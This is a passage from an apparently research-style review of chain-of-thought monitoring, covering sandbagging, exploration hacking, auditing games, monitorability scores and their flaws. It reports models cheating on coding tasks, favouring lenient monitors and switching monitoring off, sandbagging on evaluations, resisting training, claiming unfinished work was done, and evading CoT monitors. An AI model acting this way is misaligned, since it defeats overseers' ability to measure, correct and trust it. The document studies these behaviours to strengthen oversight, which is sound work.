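| Length | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

On coding, the models cheated about as often as before, but their CoTs now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Training can therefore make a model much more candid while hardly changing its behaviour. The method worked much less well on judging, partly because of false alarms. Models trained on the true reward wrote that they were aiming for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged this as suspicious even though it was correct in this task.

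Much smaller details of training may matter too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. One run included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to limit how far a model drifts from its starting point. That model's CoT didn't match what it did when it cheated, while the CoT of the model trained without the penalty did. Few developers would have expected a KL penalty to affect whether a model's CoT is candid, but two runs are too few to support a general rule.

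### An attempt to measure willingness

In August 2026, a group of researchers tried to directly measure what they called monitorability disposition, a model's willingness to flag its own misbehaviour and to stay monitored while it works. They gave models tools that each reported misbehaviour to a particular monitor, and a matching set that switched the monitors off for the rest of the task. In one version, the choice was between an AI monitor and a human one. In another, it was between an AI monitor and three humans described as junior, senior and lead.

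The tasks tempted the models into fairly mild misbehaviour. Some maths and science questions came with a hint, occasionally presented as leaked material. Other tasks asked for a recommendation, such as financial advice, after giving the model a detail such as the user's age. The researchers always instructed the models to report any misbehaviour in their CoT, but varied the pressure to use the tools. A separate judge, GPT-5, then decided which cases warranted a report and how serious they were.

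| Pressure to use the tools | Reports as a share of cases that deserved one |
|---|---|
| Use was optional | about 16% |
| Use was compulsory | about 87% |
| Use counted towards the model's evaluation | about 147% |

The last figure exceeds 100% because models reported things that didn't need reporting. The extra reports were nearly all about minor matters. Reports of moderately serious misbehaviour stayed close to zero under all three conditions, and no model reported a case that the judge considered highly serious.

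The models also favoured the monitors that sounded least strict, usually choosing the AI monitor or the junior human and almost never the lead. Many cited the AI's efficiency, although the tool descriptions had not mentioned efficiency. The models least willing to report were also more likely to switch monitoring off. Models that had asked for monitoring tended to turn to another monitor rather than give up when the researchers temporarily blocked their first choice.

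These differences between models suggest a real trait, but the experiment doesn't isolate it well. A model may fail to report that a hint influenced it because it is unwilling to, or because it can't tell. The results also depend on a single AI judge, and a model could be poor at filing reports but good at reasoning openly. The jump from 16% to 87% is more useful to a developer, since it shows how much apparent willingness can depend on the instructions. A trait that changes this much with a line in the prompt is a weak basis for predicting what a model will do elsewhere.

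### Is candour easier to verify than alignment?

A defender of monitoring can accept that candour is a disposition but reply that it is much narrower than alignment. A firm could learn that its bookkeeper writes everything down without knowing whether the bookkeeper is kind, loyal or honest about money. Candour is also easier to test than alignment. A tester can put a hint in the prompt, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, without deciding what good values are.

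Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a method built on this idea. Researchers at Scale AI first trained models to acknowledge hints in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion of the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for following misleading hints. All the models learned to exploit the hints, but those with the earlier training almost always admitted it, including for kinds of hint not covered in that training. Siegel and Turpin present transparent misbehaviour as a practical alternative to perfect alignment, which nobody can currently achieve.

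This is evidence that developers can train and test candour separately. However, Yan and Hewitt object that such methods assume the developer already knows what kind of cheating to expect, whereas monitoring is most useful for the kinds nobody foresaw. Their own method avoids this assumption, but only for misbehaviour that the reward encourages, so it would not reveal an aim the model had picked up in some other way.

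Candour and values may not be independent either. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research discusses work on motivated reasoning, where a model's reasoning justifies a conclusion it was already disposed to reach. As training moved a model's real incentives further from its stated values, its CoT contained more motivated reasoning, and the model misled monitors more often. If this holds widely, the models whose values have drifted furthest will tend to be the least candid, and they are also the ones that most need monitoring.

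Candor about a plan also differs from candor about a hint in what the model stands to lose. A model loses nothing by admitting that it used a hint, but a misaligned model that writes down a plan to escape its developer's control will probably lose the chance to carry it out. To stay candid anyway, it would need either a habit of candor that it doesn't think to break or a commitment to openness that outweighs its other aims. Such a commitment is one of the values its developers intend it to have, so verifying it would mean verifying part of alignment.

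The defender is therefore right that candour is narrower than alignment in what a developer has to define and measure, but candour has to hold in the same situations, including those where the model has most to gain by abandoning it. Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could become a central part of oversight as necessity weakens. The experts disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use, because a model might learn to be forthcoming only in training.

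### Training history as a substitute for knowing a model's values

If a habit of openness survives because nothing in training worked against it, a developer might check the training instead of the model. The model can't sandbag training records, and they can also show what caused a change in its behaviour. Google could attribute the loss of candour to its penalty because it had a comparable run without one.

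The records have to be right, though, and developers have made mistakes about their own training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident. Redwood adds that Anthropic's claims about risk did not depend much on CoT monitoring, and that OpenAI appeared to have kept its own CoTs free of such pressure. But when OpenAI checked with a new automated system, it found that it had accidentally let graders see the CoT in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5.

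The OpenAI incidents also show that a model's training history is a weak guide to its candour. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of monitorability, although they couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. They still expect that enough pressure from CoT grading would reduce monitorability. So accidental grading doesn't necessarily teach a model to hide its reasoning, and Yan and Hewitt's experiments show that a model can write uninformative CoTs after training that never graded them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which responds to an early draft, argues that outsiders should increasingly check whether companies have enough evidence for claims like these.

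A useful training history would also have to cover more than reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, though the researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. If some of the fine-tuning examples came from an older model whose CoTs had been under pressure during training, the new model could pick up the older model's habits, and a record of the new model's own training would not show that pressure.

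A complete and accurate training history can show that a model was never rewarded for hiding its reasoning, which makes an accidental habit of concealment less likely. But it would still leave open what the model would do if it had acquired a harmful aim some other way and worked out for itself that openness would hinder that aim.

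## Whether a test can work on an uncooperative model

The first disagreement is over whether any test can give a trustworthy result when the model is inclined to mislead the tester. Defenders of ability tests need such a test to be possible. In practice, so do people who rely on the necessity argument, because opaque serial depth, which needs no cooperation from the model, sets too loose a limit. Sceptics think no such test is possible, at least without evidence about the model's aims. Researchers have proposed several tests that might work on such a model. Each assumes something about the model, but usually something much weaker than good values.

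### What each kind of test assumes

Many of the arguments go back to a 2023 essay by the researcher Evan Hubinger, as Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* acknowledges. Hubinger sorted evaluations by what must be true of the model before a tester can trust the result.

| Evaluation | What the tester does | What must be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural test | Gives the model tasks and scores its answers | It is not gaming the test |
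| Test after reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for succeeding, then scores it | It is not exploration hacking |
| Test after supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on correct examples of the same kind as the test, then scores it | It is not gradient hacking |
| Test of understanding | Checks how well researchers understand the model's internal workings | Unknown |

Hubinger did not expect plain tests to stay reliable for advanced models. A model can game tests without being good at recognising them, by assuming it is being tested until it sees something no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise.

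A model would be gradient hacking if it thought in a way that made its own training go wrong. For example, it might commit to failing badly if it ever notices that its goals have changed, which would push training to leave those goals unchanged. Hubinger thought this would be very hard, because the model would have to predict how small changes to its own network affect its thinking. Tests after supervised fine-tuning should therefore stay trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. Hubinger made exceptions for models that can record their commitments in a database or edit their own weights.

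Both kinds of training test measure only what a model can do once someone has trained it to, not what it would do by default. Hubinger concluded that a robust test of alignment would probably have to come from understanding the model's internals, which nobody yet knew how to evaluate.

A developer may be able to establish monitorability before alignment if monitorability depends on something the model can't do, because the more robust tests are tests of ability. These tests don't help if it depends on a habit of candour, since the training they use would overwrite the habit the tester wanted to measure.

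### Why training reveals more than asking

A model has a lot of control over what it writes but very little over how training changes it. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* uses this contrast to explain why a scheming model might be unable to bypass training. The model can deliberately write a wrong answer, but the training algorithm calculates which adjustments to the network would make the right answer more likely, and makes them regardless of the model's reasoning.

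An early experiment supports this. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training them on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but somewhat less reliably.

The difference comes from who supplies the successful examples. In supervised fine-tuning the tester does, so the model learns from them even if it would never have produced them. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each attempt, and training lasts 100,000 attempts. The chance that it succeeds even once is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 10%, so the run will probably contain nothing to reinforce. Many current methods also judge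 each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so they have no difference to learn from when every attempt in the group gets the same score.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) break this kind of resistance into five requirements. A model must realise that it is in training, be inclined to think strategically about that, work out an effective strategy, act on it, and keep it up throughout training. To study the last requirement, they trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to underperform on coding tasks that seemed to come from a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the checks on ordinary tasks and about 20% on the tasks that seemed to be from the evaluation. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the low score of a version lightly trained to underperform, but barely changed the score of a thoroughly trained one. A similar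 model's performance on a test of biological knowledge fell even though the researchers were rewarding it for improving.

Supervised training on good examples then restored the thoroughly trained coding model's performance in about 100 steps. Monitors that read its CoT also detected it easily, because it reasoned openly about underperforming.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether twelve frontier models would do this without special training. The models could read files about their supposed training and what a high score would lead to. A judge model classed 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files gave full details, and 17.9% when they gave the least information. When the researchers put the minimal information in the instructions, exploration hacking was rare. Many models reasoned about the training and then did their best anyway. The researchers conclude that these models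 could work out a strategy but mostly weren't inclined to act on it. This is a problem for an inability argument, since the reinforcement-learning test then works on such models partly because of their dispositions.

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests making resistance harder by starting with human demonstrations, or by training several different models on the best attempt that any of them makes. A group of sandbagging models would then have to avoid exactly the same behaviours consistently. One lapse might start a cascade, in which the model learns to sandbag a little less, tries more things and so reveals more. But reinforcement learning on password-locked models was not fast enough to suggest that rapid cascades happen. Jang and colleagues add that models resist less successfully on tasks with finely graded scores than on multiple-choice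 questions. Redwood Research is highly uncertain about how hard sandbagging is to prevent, and thinks the answer varies a lot between domains.

### The auditing games

UK AISI ran a contest to see which methods detect sandbagging when testers don't know which models are doing it (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar performed like a much smaller model on many tasks unless it saw a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of them, and then another 80 in which it could train them.

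Without training, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. One of the innocent models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, padded to look bigger. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. After training, the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%, but it still judged only two of the five models correctly.

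The researchers assessed ten methods in all. They tried the sandbagging probes, fuzzing and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | What it involves | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Reading answers for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting | Trying many prompts to see which raise the score | Unreliable, since innocent models often improved as much |
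| User persona attacks | Having the model write the user's or developer's side of the conversation | Sandbaggers gave away no more than innocent models |
| Deception probes | Using a simple classifier to look for signs of dishonesty in internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but harmless oddities set them off |
| Sandbagging probes | The same, trained on examples of sandbagging | About as useful, and would have missed Oak |
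| Fuzzing | Adding random noise to the network to disrupt the sandbagging | Sometimes raised scores, but not only for sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders | Splitting internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suggestive features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on the test's own tasks | Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration | Brought out full performance in both sandbaggers |
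| Training on other tasks | Fine-tuning on a demonstration from a different test | Worked on Cedar and failed on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Training the model to stop refusing requests | Restored nothing |

One correct demonstration from the right test was therefore more useful than weeks of reading. It was less useful for identifying which models had been holding back, because models that hadn't been sometimes improved too. One of them gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions. This is acceptable for a developer making an inability argument, which depends on the most the model can do, whether the model had been holding back or had just needed an example. The drawback is that the developer may reject a monitor that would have worked.

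However, the demonstration had to come from the right test. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises. When training it on other tasks had no effect, the team lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, similarly found in small models that training without the cue for sandbagging did not restore the ability. They also found that a detector proven on one model could fail on a revised one.

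Reading a model's internal activity looks attractive because the model probably has less control over it than over its answers, but results so far are mixed. Soopal and colleagues found that some of their probes flagged nearly every example from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so those probes were detecting the fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

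In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the models the flaw, and a model that developed it naturally may behave differently. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might adapt to resist training, which Cedar did not do. But such a model might also be easier to catch, because it would have to think about what it was doing. Redwood Research also considers it unclear how results from such games carry over to real models.

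### Training tests for hidden reasoning

Training is a much better test of whether a model can reason silently than of whether it can disguise the reasoning it writes.

To test silent reasoning, the tester needs only questions and correct answers, without worked solutions. Schulz proposes restricting the answer, for example to a single letter, so that the model can't use it as scratch paper. Meaningless filler tokens would replace the CoT, because even empty positions give a Transformer more room for parallel calculation. The tester would train the model to solve tasks in this form and then measure how well it does. Exploration hacking can't interfere, since this training involves no exploration. Schulz expects that current models could not keep sandbagging through such training, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

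If a model still fails at a dangerous task after this training, the developer has fairly strong evidence that it needs a CoT for that task. But the method requires a set of correct answers, so it suits chemistry questions better than tasks like planning to take over a company's servers, for which nobody has such a set.

Good demonstrations of disguised reasoning are much harder to get. A tester can use reinforcement learning to reward the model for evading the monitor, but Schulz points out that models do learn to evade a monitor if this training goes on long enough. The test therefore can't show that the model is unable to evade the monitor, only how much training it needed to learn how. The developer must then argue that ordinary training exerted less pressure than that. Schulz calls this comparison an open problem.

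Schulz suggests a way around it that relies on transfer learning, the tendency to learn a second task faster after learning a similar one:

1. Use reinforcement learning to teach one copy of the model to disguise its reasoning in one domain, and another copy to do so in a second domain. Save the successful CoTs.
2. Return to the original model. Train it to imitate the CoTs from the first domain and then those from the second, and record how much training each takes.
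3. Repeat this with the order reversed, in case one domain is harder.

Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps in the first domain and 200 in the second. It probably learned the skill in the first and reused it in the second. If it takes 200 steps and then 190, it probably had the skill from the start. The model's willingness should matter little, because imitation doesn't depend on what the model tries.

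Nobody has shown that this skill transfers between domains. If it doesn't, the two times will be similar whether or not the model started with the skill, so a tester would first have to try the method on models that almost certainly lack it. A model could also block the first step by exploration hacking. The tester would then have no CoTs to save, but this failure would be harder to mistake for a good result.

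### Comparisons that need less cooperation

A tester can also compare the model with something easier to trust, such as a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved earlier in training. The earliest useful checkpoint is the base model, which has only been through pretraining. Schulz would use a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning to judge translations of the finished model's CoT. A second model writes the translations and earns a reward when the checkpoint assigns high probability to both the translation and the answer. If the translator used a private code, the checkpoint couldn't decode it and the reward would fall. The method still relies on the plausible assumption that the checkpoint has no hidden reasoning of its own.

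Checkpoints also show when a behaviour began. Astra's poor work on safety research, for example, emerged during reinforcement learning. But tests on an old checkpoint can't rule out abilities the model gained later, and Astra's control over its CoT also grew during reinforcement learning.

Another approach is to compare scores across model generations. Redwood Research suggests looking for scores that rise with scale and then fall, which could be a sign of sandbagging. By that standard, the steep drop in CoT controllability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 warrants further investigation. Reinforcement learning could also explain the drop, since it reduced control in a small open model that is unlikely to have been scheming. Trends like this can be grounds for suspecting sandbagging, but they are seldom enough to confirm it or rule it out.

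Perplexity may be a better measure, because it correlates with silent reasoning ability and pretraining directly optimises it. A developer could forecast a model's silent ability from the perplexity of its base version and investigate if the finished model scored far below the forecast. The forecast would have to be fairly precise to detect a shortfall, and changes in architecture would make it less accurate.

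The comparison that has worked best so far changes a detail that shouldn't matter. In 2025 Redwood Research proposed relabelling safety research as capabilities research to see whether a model's performance changed. OpenAI's paired coding tasks did essentially this and exposed a difference in Astra's work that its monitors had mostly missed. The test worked without Astra's cooperation because Astra reacted to the labels, which a more careful sandbagger might avoid doing.

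A tester can also try to change what the model believes. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a harmless data-analysis test. The model is told that it stands in for a test of dangerous abilities and that scoring too high carries a penalty. A schemer that comes to believe this might sandbag, which would reveal a general tendency to do so. A schemer that doubts the story has no reason to sandbag, so the test works only if the model accepts it. The test also can't establish that a particular low score elsewhere was due to sandbagging.

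Statistical checks need even less cooperation from the model, but they can easily miss deliberate underperformance. A model that knows the right answers and avoids them should do worse than random guessing. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform did not score below chance, although one of them began to favour certain answer positions, which a different check would have caught. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) investigates this position preference and acknowledges that a sophisticated model could also imitate a normal spread of answers.

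### The bootstrapping argument

Spoiling a test takes some planning, and a model that can't do all of it silently has to write some of it down. So models that try to sandbag but reveal it in their written reasoning should appear before any model that can sandbag in secret. Taylor and colleagues think catching this reasoning as it happens may be the best hope of detecting real sandbagging, provided that sandbagging undetected remains hard.

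Developers could use this to carry trust from one generation of models to the next:

1. Sandbagging undetected takes a certain amount of reasoning, *R*.
2. The current model can do only a smaller amount, *s*, without writing.
3. Any attempt to sandbag therefore leaves traces in the CoT, where a monitor can find them.
4. If there are no traces, the model was not sandbagging, and the developer can believe the tests that measured *s*.
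5. The next model's *s* is only slightly larger and still below *R*, so the developer can repeat the argument.

This argument doesn't require the model to have good values. The chain can begin with a model too weak to plan anything silently, and it ends when *s* gets close to *R*. The fifth step is the weakest. The developer has to estimate the next model's *s* by forecasting how fast silent ability grows. Taking *s* from a test of that model would be circular, because the argument is supposed to show that the test is trustworthy.

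Astra shows how a sudden jump can break such a forecast. In UK AISI's tests of silent maths, the limit rose from 6-minute problems to 40-minute ones. If *R* corresponds to 20 minutes, which is a guess because nobody has measured it, the argument would hold for an increase of up to 3.3 times, but this one was 6.7 times. There would then have been no intermediate model that could attempt sandbagging but not hide it.

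The institute found out about Astra's new ability because Astra displayed it. A model that had made the same jump but wanted to hide it could have aimed for 8 minutes, which would have looked like ordinary progress. The bootstrapping argument is therefore no longer a reason to trust Astra's low scores.

*R* may also be smaller than it seems. Soopal and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Siegel in which models told to sandbag, and told about a CoT monitor, got past it 16% to 36% of the time. Because of the instruction, these models didn't have to decide whether to sandbag. A model acting for itself would have more to work out, though perhaps not much more in a test it has often seen described.

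Schulz similarly predicts that a model that deliberately hides its thoughts should start with unfamiliar language, which a reader would notice, before it manages the harder task of hiding meanings in ordinary-looking text. This warning also depends on the order in which abilities develop, because a model may skip the unfamiliar language if it already has the harder skill by the time it understands its situation well enough to want it.

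Habits are a different problem because they need no plan. Cedar sandbagged without reasoning about it because the red team had directly trained it to. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers could do something similar by mistake, for instance through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or by training against open refusals in a way that teaches the model to underperform quietly instead. Astra's poor work on safety research may be an example, since most of it involved no written decision to withhold help. The bootstrapping argument can't rule such habits out, but the other remedies should work best on them, because a model acting out of habit is less likely to adapt when a tester changes the labels or trains it on a good example.

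A plan can also turn into a habit. Early in training, a model might write out its reasons for underperforming, earn a reward, and go on underperforming after it stops writing them out. The first attempt would have been visible only to someone reading the CoTs at that point in training.

How much of training a developer reads therefore matters. Suppose that a model writes down such a plan in 20 training episodes, and that a monitor recognises 90% of the plans it reads. If the monitor reads a random 5% of episodes, the chance that it misses all 20 plans is (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)^20, or about 40%. If it reads every episode, the chance is practically zero, unless the same flaw makes it miss every plan. OpenAI's AI review of its frontier reinforcement learning runs should help with its future models. For a model already trained, the developer would need saved CoTs from all of training and evidence that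 no grader penalised what the model wrote in them.

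## What a good score on a monitorability test shows

Even if a model isn't trying to mislead anyone, a developer can read too much into a monitor's good score. Defenders of monitoring would count the score as good evidence that the monitor would also catch the model doing something seriously harmful. Sceptics would reply that it shows only that the monitor can spot what was in the tests, much of which was mild or harmless.

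The most thorough set of tests so far comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes the research, and OpenAI's 2025 summary counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor tries to infer some property of a model's behaviour, often from the CoT alone. To score the monitor, the researchers need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the CoT, which they get in three ways.

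### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model chooses D much more often with the note than without it, the note influenced the model, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the CoT. Other versions are closer to ordinary use, such as having the model diagnose a patient with or without seeing the patient's own guess.

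In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few known ways to solve it. One physics question gives the distance that a muon (a short-lived particle) travels before it decays, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three methods, each using particular results from relativity. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the CoT.

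In an outcome-property test, the model's actions or answer show what it did. For example, the researchers set a programming task with a requirement that should be impossible to meet without cheating, such as an extremely short running time. If the program passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it. In another test, the model works on a copy of OpenAI's own code, with instructions to do an ordinary job and also to sabotage something. The monitor doesn't see the instruction to sabotage.

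### The score

For outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues multiply two shares:

score = share of real cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it leaves alone

They call this g-mean². Yan and Hewitt's score for their monitor has the same form, so flagging half of the cases at random again gives 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that is right on 99% of each kind of case scores 0.98.

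The score is designed not to depend on how often the model misbehaves. Otherwise, a model that often cheats and one that seldom cheats would get different scores even if their CoTs were equally revealing. But a developer who uses the monitor has to consider how often the model misbehaves. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are harmful. The monitor that scores 0.98 catches 99 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

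A single score also doesn't show which kind of mistake the monitor makes. A score of 0.81 could come from a monitor that misses 19% of harmful acts and never raises a false alarm, or from one that catches every harmful act and wrongly flags 19% of harmless ones. The first monitor is much worse where a missed act could be a disaster.

Process tests have no clear negative cases, because a model may use the right method and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic error. Their score is therefore the share of correct solutions in which the monitor finds a valid method.

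### A hint that doubles the rate of an answer

Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model answering a question chooses B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 60 of 100 runs with a hint pointing to B. The model would choose B about 30 times anyway, so the hint accounts for at least about half of the 60. It could account for more if it also led the model away from B in some runs that would otherwise have ended in B.

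Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least the minimum share of these answers that must be due to the hint:

minimum share = (60% − 30%) / 60% = 50%

sensitivity = share of the 60 answers flagged / minimum share, up to a maximum of 1

They multiply this by a measure of how well the monitor avoids false alarms. To calculate that measure, they find the share of runs without the hint that the monitor correctly doesn't flag, and the same share for runs where the model saw the hint but didn't choose B. They then multiply the two shares and take the square root.

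Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this sensitivity is only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. They also derive a lower limit. In this example, the limits are:

| Answers flagged, out of 60 | Sensitivity | True share of hint-caused answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 0% to 50% |
| 30 | 1 | 0% to 100% |
| 45 | 1 | 50% to 100% |
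| 60 | 1 | 100% |

A monitor that flags 30 answers gets full marks, but those could all be the 30 that the model would have given anyway. A high score is also easier to get by luck. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random would get full marks for sensitivity here and an overall score of 0.5, twice its overall score in an outcome-property test.

The worst case is unlikely with a reasonable monitor. Guan and colleagues wrote examples by hand in which the model mentions the hint but gives the hinted answer for other reasons, and their monitor rarely flagged these. The uncertainty also shrinks if the model hardly ever gives the hinted answer without the hint, since nearly all the hinted answers must then be due to it. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended questions over multiple-choice ones. A weak hint makes the problem worse. If the hint raised the rate of hinted answers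 only from 30% to 31%, a monitor could get a perfect sensitivity score by flagging one in 31 of those answers.

### What the tests found

Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Models that wrote longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor that saw the actions and final answer as well as the CoT usually did best.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Most of the benefit came from the CoT that the model wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, so the models revealed more in their CoTs than to the user.

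The best evidence for the defenders comes from the outcome-property tests. The researchers reviewed the misbehaviour that GPT-5 Thinking, acting as the monitor, had apparently missed. In all but one group of tests, every miss they found seemed to be a case where the test had wrongly labelled the behaviour as bad. The exception was a group of tasks that models couldn't complete because their tools had failed or information was missing. Some models claimed to have done the work, and their CoTs gave no sign that this was a lie. Such a lie takes almost no reasoning, so the necessity argument doesn't apply to it.

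Averages hide other weak spots. OpenAI reports very low scores on a test in which models judge who is in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, and may side with the user to please them. The researchers used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have raised the scores of OpenAI's other models if they write like the monitors.

### Models trained to obscure their reasoning

A test of monitorability should at least give a low score to a model known to be hard to monitor. To check this, Guan and colleagues trained two models, each about the size of o4-mini, with rewards that discouraged readable reasoning.

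They rewarded the first for writing CoTs that made its later actions hard to predict. Its overall score fell sharply, mainly because it wrote much less. Its CoTs later stopped getting shorter, but the score kept falling as some of them shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". Anyone reading these CoTs would have noticed that something was wrong, so this was an easy case.

They penalised the second model only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible programming tasks and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the effect was small because these topics seldom came up in training. Only one of their 13 evaluations detected the change, which they take as a reason to use many different tests.

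It is also a reason not to rely on an average. If the score on one of 13 evaluations falls by 0.3 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only about 0.02, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A model that has become less open about one kind of misbehaviour can therefore keep a good overall score, and if no test covers that kind, no score will reflect the change. Both models learned to hide their reasoning because the researchers rewarded it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tests would detect a model that chose to hide its reasoning only when it mattered.

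### Problems that appeared when others ran the tests

OpenAI released most of the tests in April 2026. In August, outside researchers who had been using them published a critique. They considered the work valuable but found practical problems that affect what a score means.

Intervention tests can use only questions on which the hint clearly changes the model's answer. The critics tested three small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. About 20% of the 90 competition maths problems in AIME met this condition on average, and only 3% to 5% of the 500 problems in MATH did. That leaves roughly 15 to 25 usable questions from each set. The usable questions also differ between models, so two models' AIME scores are based on different sets of questions.

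The critics also rebuilt the programming tasks that were meant to be impossible and found that some could be solved. The length limits come from shortening an existing solution and assuming that nobody could write a much shorter one. One of these solutions had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an honest 93-character program that passed every check. In one set of tasks with a demanding time limit and an explicit warning not to cheat, its programs passed all the checks in 14 of 125 runs. All 14 were honest, so a monitor that correctly reported no cheating would have been marked wrong each time.

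Stricter limits caused a different problem. The model treated a limit of 20 characters as a typing error, changed it to 2,000 and wrote a normal program. It is hard to say whether that is cheating. When the critics counted only cheating for which the model gave no good reason, the monitor's score on the tasks with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points. The flaw in the test had made the monitor look worse than it was, so errors of this kind don't always give false reassurance.

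Their broadest objection is that only outcome-property tests concern harmful acts. An intervention test measures how well a model reports what influenced its answer, and a process test measures how fully it writes out its steps. A model could do both very well on exam questions and still write nothing about a theft it was committing.

### Why better-behaved models are harder to test

One reason Guan and colleagues include harmless behaviour is that they can only measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour if the model misbehaves, and better-aligned models do this less often. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they say they omit results from outcome-property tests with fewer than three positive instances. A published score could therefore rest on as few as three cases of misbehaviour. If those cases were independent, a monitor that catches half of all misbehaviour would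 catch all three one time in eight.

Developers can measure monitorability most directly on a model that misbehaves often and openly. When a model hardly ever misbehaves in tests, they have little direct evidence of what its CoT would look like if it did, whether the model is well aligned or merely careful during tests.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that if a model's CoT is informative about harmless things, it will also be informative about harmful ones. Guan and colleagues found correlations between their different kinds of test, which give this assumption some support for current models, but OpenAI calls it an open question how well the neutral tests predict real failures. The assumption is weakest for plans to do serious harm, because revealing such a plan in the CoT could prevent the model from carrying it out.

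The other way is to tell the model to misbehave, as in the sabotage tests. This provides plenty of cases, but a model that follows an instruction may reason differently from one whose own goals lead it to misbehave. For instance, its CoT may mention the instruction, which would make the misbehavior easier for the monitor to detect than in real use.

### A cheaper measure of readability

Emmons and colleagues measure legibility and coverage, which doesn't require any misbehaviour. Another AI model reads a CoT and scores it from 0 to 4 on each. Suppose the question asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A CoT that contains only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

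They score CoTs only from correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably needed to write its reasoning down. They also tested the scoring by spoiling good CoTs, for example by encoding the text or removing paragraphs, and the scores fell as they should.

This measure takes few resources to use, and a developer can apply it to any model whose CoT they can read. But it doesn't test whether a monitor can detect anything. A model with harmful aims would get the same marks as an honest one for solving the same maths problem in the same way. A model can also get full marks for coverage on a multiple-choice question by saying it guessed, a loophole the measure's designers accept. They leave deliberate evasion to separate stress tests.

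All five models tested scored above 95%, so the scores are of little use for ranking them, but they do provide a baseline. If a later model from the same developer scored 80%, something would have changed.

### Comparisons between models

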